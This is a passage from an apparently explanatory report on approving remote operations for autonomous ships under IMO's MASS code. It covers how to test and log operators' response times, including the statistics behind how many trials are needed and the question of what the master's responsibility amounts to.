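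The societies' international association, IACS, takes a similar view. Its position paper *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)* identifies the absence of clear requirements as the main obstacle to autonomous ships. IACS is drafting recommendations on risk assessment and communications, and is still considering whether remote operations centres need separate ones. A company working with DNV, Japan's ClassNK or any other society should therefore ask at the first meeting whether the society expects a stated response time, and whether that time is an average or a maximum.

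ISO/TS 23860, from 2022, defines terms for autonomous ship systems but doesn't set a required response time. RBAT is a risk assessment tool from EMSA, and IMO lists it among several methods that a company might use. A risk assessment can show what a late takeover would lead to, but the response time used in it has to come from another source, preferably trials.

### What the company should submit

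IMO divides approval into five steps, which can overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The code specifies the main documents, and the right-hand column below suggests what each should contain about requests to intervene.

| Document | What to include |
|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Readiness levels, number of ships per operator, and where each arrangement applies |
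| Task allocation summary | Who answers each kind of request, their workload, and the help they get on screen |
| Risk assessment | What happens if the operator is late, nobody answers, or two ships call at once |
| Verification and validation plan | Number of trials, conditions, what counts as late, and how many late responses are acceptable |
| Test reports | Every response time, including the late ones |

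Under paragraph 7.10, the company should verify that the safety measures in its risk assessment work. If the assessment relies on an operator being ready within 6 minutes, that response time is also a safety measure, and the test plan should include a test of it.

The response deadline also needs testing. It is a minimum, so running many ordinary encounters is a weak test of it. Tests should concentrate on the cases the designer calculated to be worst, such as a fast ship turning towards the autonomous one while a generator is overheating. At least some tests should let the deadline expire with nobody answering, to show that the fallback still works when it starts at the last moment. Simulators can run thousands of such cases, but IMO doesn't accept simulation as a replacement for full-scale tests.

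The code's model certificates have no field for either time, but they have space for the conditions for transferring control and for limits on the centre that concern the "human element". The company could ask the flag state to enter both times there. Surveyors, who inspect the ship and the centre every year, could then compare the records with those times.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a centre runs a series of trials and no operator is late. If a share p of all responses would be on time, the chance that n independent trials all go well is pⁿ. The centre can claim p with 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5% or less:

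n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln p

To support a claim that at least 95% of responses are on time, the centre needs 59 trials with no late responses. If the true share were lower than 95%, this result would happen less than 1 time in 20. The table also shows how many trials the centre needs if it allows one late response.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, none late | Trials needed, one late |
|---|---|---|
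| At least 90% on time | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% on time | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% on time | 299 | 473 |

These numbers are large for ship research. The ferry experiment by Veitch and colleagues had 32 participants. Even with no late responses, a trial of that size supports only the claim that at least about 91% of responses will be on time, so up to 1 in 11 could still be late.

A centre that has not yet set a maximum response time can use the same arithmetic to set one. If it runs 59 trials and takes the slowest response as the maximum, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of responses will be no slower.

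Even a good centre can fail. One that responds on time in 99% of cases has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a late response. With 93 trials and one late response allowed, its chance of passing rises to 76%, so the longer test may be worth running.

The company has to choose the number of trials before it starts. If it gets a late response and starts again, the confidence figure no longer holds. A centre where exactly 95% of responses are on time has about a 5% chance of getting 59 on-time responses in a row, but if it can attempt the series five times, it has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. The flag state should therefore ask to see every trial, including any that the company abandoned.

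Each readiness level also needs its own trials, because results from operators at a workstation don't show how an operator who is asleep would respond. With four levels and 59 trials each, the total is 236.

#### Sixty trials with six people

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated trials with the same person usually aren't. Suppose one operator in ten is always late, perhaps because they find the displays confusing. If a centre tests 60 different people, the group will almost certainly include at least one such operator. If it tests six people ten times each, there is a 53% chance that none of the six is always late and all 60 trials go well.

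A common correction estimates how many independent trials the repeated ones are worth:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.3, an invented but plausible value, 60 trials with six people count as about 16 independent trials. With no late responses, they support a claim of about 83% instead of 95%. If ρ is 1, they count as six trials and support a claim of only 61%.

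A centre with only six operators can avoid part of this problem by testing all of them, so that it doesn't have to draw conclusions about people it hasn't tested. It still needs enough trials for each person, and a new operator has to go through the same trials before going on call.

Operators get faster with practice. By the tenth trial, they know how the alert sounds and have probably guessed what kind of problem is coming. Each operator's first response may be the most realistic and is worth reporting separately.

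### Quiet hours and surprise

In most published experiments, participants waited minutes rather than hours for a request. A trial for approval should match real working conditions more closely, using the centre's own operators on their normal shifts, including nights. IMO wants remote operators to help validate the system in real-case scenarios before it gets its certificates.

Testing with realistic waits before each request takes a lot of operator time. If each request comes after four quiet hours, 59 trials take 236 hours and 299 take almost 1,200. Including several requests in each session would reduce the total, but only the first would come after a full quiet period. One compromise is to use short sessions to identify which situations take operators longest to understand, and then reserve the long sessions for those.

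People in a simulator know that something will happen, even after four quiet hours. Unannounced drills in normal service avoid this. IMO asks for joint drills for onboard crew and remote operators but doesn't ask for unannounced ones, so the company would have to propose them.

A drill must not create a new danger, and a false collision warning about a real ship could make an operator steer that ship off course. A safer drill calls the operator to a real ship in open water, while the automation keeps steering and has plenty of time. The operator comes to the controls, assesses the actual traffic and answers a question about it. Traffic in open water is easy to understand, so this drill mainly measures how long people take to notice the alert and reach the controls. The simulator can measure how long they take to understand heavy traffic.

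Drills also have side effects. Nightly drills will disrupt operators' sleep and may lead them to treat real requests as exercises. If drills come every Monday, operators will learn to expect them then. A few drills a year for each person, at random times, is probably a reasonable start, although it would take years to reach 59 this way.

The flag state can issue a provisional certificate, which lets a ship begin operating in a limited area for a limited period while tests continue. IMO asks for extra protection during these tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. For example, the company could keep one navigator at the controls while it times how long another takes to arrive from the break room.

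### What the logs should show

Once the ship is in service, every real request provides another measurement. IMO calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including remote control and automated decisions, and asks companies to keep them for at least 30 days. MLIT would require at least two years under the Japanese draft.

How long a company keeps its logs affects how well it can check a response time. A ship that sends one request a day produces 30 records in 30 days. If no response is late, those records support a claim that, at best, about 90% of requests are answered on time. Two years of logs contain 730 records, enough to support a claim of about 99.6%. The real figure is lower, because the same few operators will have answered most of the requests. A company that wants to learn from its own requests should keep its logs far longer than IMO's minimum.

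MLIT's list of what to record includes the times of each request and takeover, as well as changes to important settings. A surveyor could therefore see that a master had lowered the visibility trigger and compare response times before and after the change.

Those two times aren't enough to check a maximum response time, because an operator can take control before understanding the traffic. The log should also show when the operator passed the readiness check, what readiness level they had declared, how long the deadline was when the request went out, and when the fallback started, if it did.

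Logs, unlike trials, will mostly record fairly easy requests, such as a planned handover before a strait. A centre could have two years of good records and still have little evidence of how it handles fog, heavy traffic and a failed radar on the same night.

### When a second ship reopens the approval

Approval applies to the arrangement the company tested. Under paragraph 6.4.2, a change to the concept of operations means repeating the affected part of the risk assessment, and the flag state may decide how much work that takes. IMO gives the example of a centre that adds a second ship.

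A second ship can request intervention while the operator is still busy with the first. Trials with one ship can't measure the resulting delay, so the company needs new trials in which the operator is already busy when the request arrives. A company that expects to grow could run these trials from the start and ask for approval in stages.

A software update or a change to the list of centres that may control the ship can also lead to a new survey. A certificate lapses if the ship moves to another flag. The new flag state then has to be satisfied that the ship complies, and it may interpret the code differently.

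### Whether an operator 20 minutes away is "prepared"

Paragraph 8.7.2 is the most likely to cause such a disagreement. Under it, operators should "always be able and prepared to take over", and the sentence ends with "without risk to the outcome of the task".

The strict reading rules out a sleeping crew, no matter how long the automation can keep the ship safe. In the chapter on watchkeeping, IMO asks for an "appropriate and effective watch", which supports this reading.

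The looser reading is based on the end of the sentence. If the automation can keep the ship safe for 25 minutes and the crew need 20 to take over, they can do so without risk to the outcome. Paragraph 8.7.4 supports this reading, since there would be little reason to give people ample time if they had to be ready at once.

Trials can't show that responses will always be on time, as the strict reading requires. Even 2,995 trials without a late response support only the claim that 99.9% of responses will be on time. A company that relies on a measured response time is therefore already using the looser reading and depends on the fallback when a response is late.

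The published commentary doesn't settle the question. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the idea of an autonomous ship, and that 8.7.2 acknowledges the problem without elaborating. She doubts whether a completely autonomous function can exist under the code. She worked from a late draft because the final text wasn't yet public. In the adopted text, equipment is autonomous if it can determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". This weakens the contradiction, because a person can be responsible for everything outside those conditions, but the definition doesn't specify how close that person has to be.

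Practice on ordinary ships suggests a middle position. Another officer keeps watch while the master sleeps, and the master is still held responsible. Having the master 20 minutes away is fairly easy to defend if someone else is awake and can respond within the deadline. It is much harder to defend letting the whole crew sleep with nobody on watch ashore, even if the calculated response time meets the deadline.

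It is also unclear where a remote operator has to be to count as on watch. IMO lets flag states treat a remote operations centre as directly associated with the bridge, so the usual watchkeeping rules can apply there. One delegation told IMO's committee that there wasn't yet enough experience to decide whether this is right. An operator at a workstation would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether one in the break room next door would. The company should get the flag state's answer in writing before basing a shift plan on it.

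### Whether the master's responsibility is real

The master is responsible for the ship at all times and should have the means to intervene when necessary. If the ship's deadline for responding is 6 minutes and the master needs 20, somebody else will have to deal with the emergency, which raises the question of what the master is then responsible for.

Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", where a company can name a person as responsible without giving them the information, time, authority and means to act. He treats time as a condition for real control because information and authority are of little use without an opportunity to intervene. He also notes that the code deals with responsibility for operating the ship but doesn't settle who is legally liable after an accident.

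The opposing argument is that a master who makes good decisions beforehand has exercised control, even if an emergency is over before they wake up. The master approves the voyage plan, and may also set the triggers and decide who has to be at the controls in a strait.

This argument holds only if the master can change the arrangement. If the company has fixed the number of ships per operator and the response time, and the master can't insist on an extra navigator for a foggy night, the master has very little control. IMO asks companies to preserve the master's overriding authority in their safety management systems. A flag state could check whether they do by asking for an example of a master using that authority to delay a ship or call in more staff.

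Leite Neves da Luz would use the experience-building phase to test the difficult cases, including overrides under time pressure and competing alerts from several ships. He expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than routine voyages. Companies have little reason to report such incidents voluntarily, so the reporting form would need a direct question about late responses.
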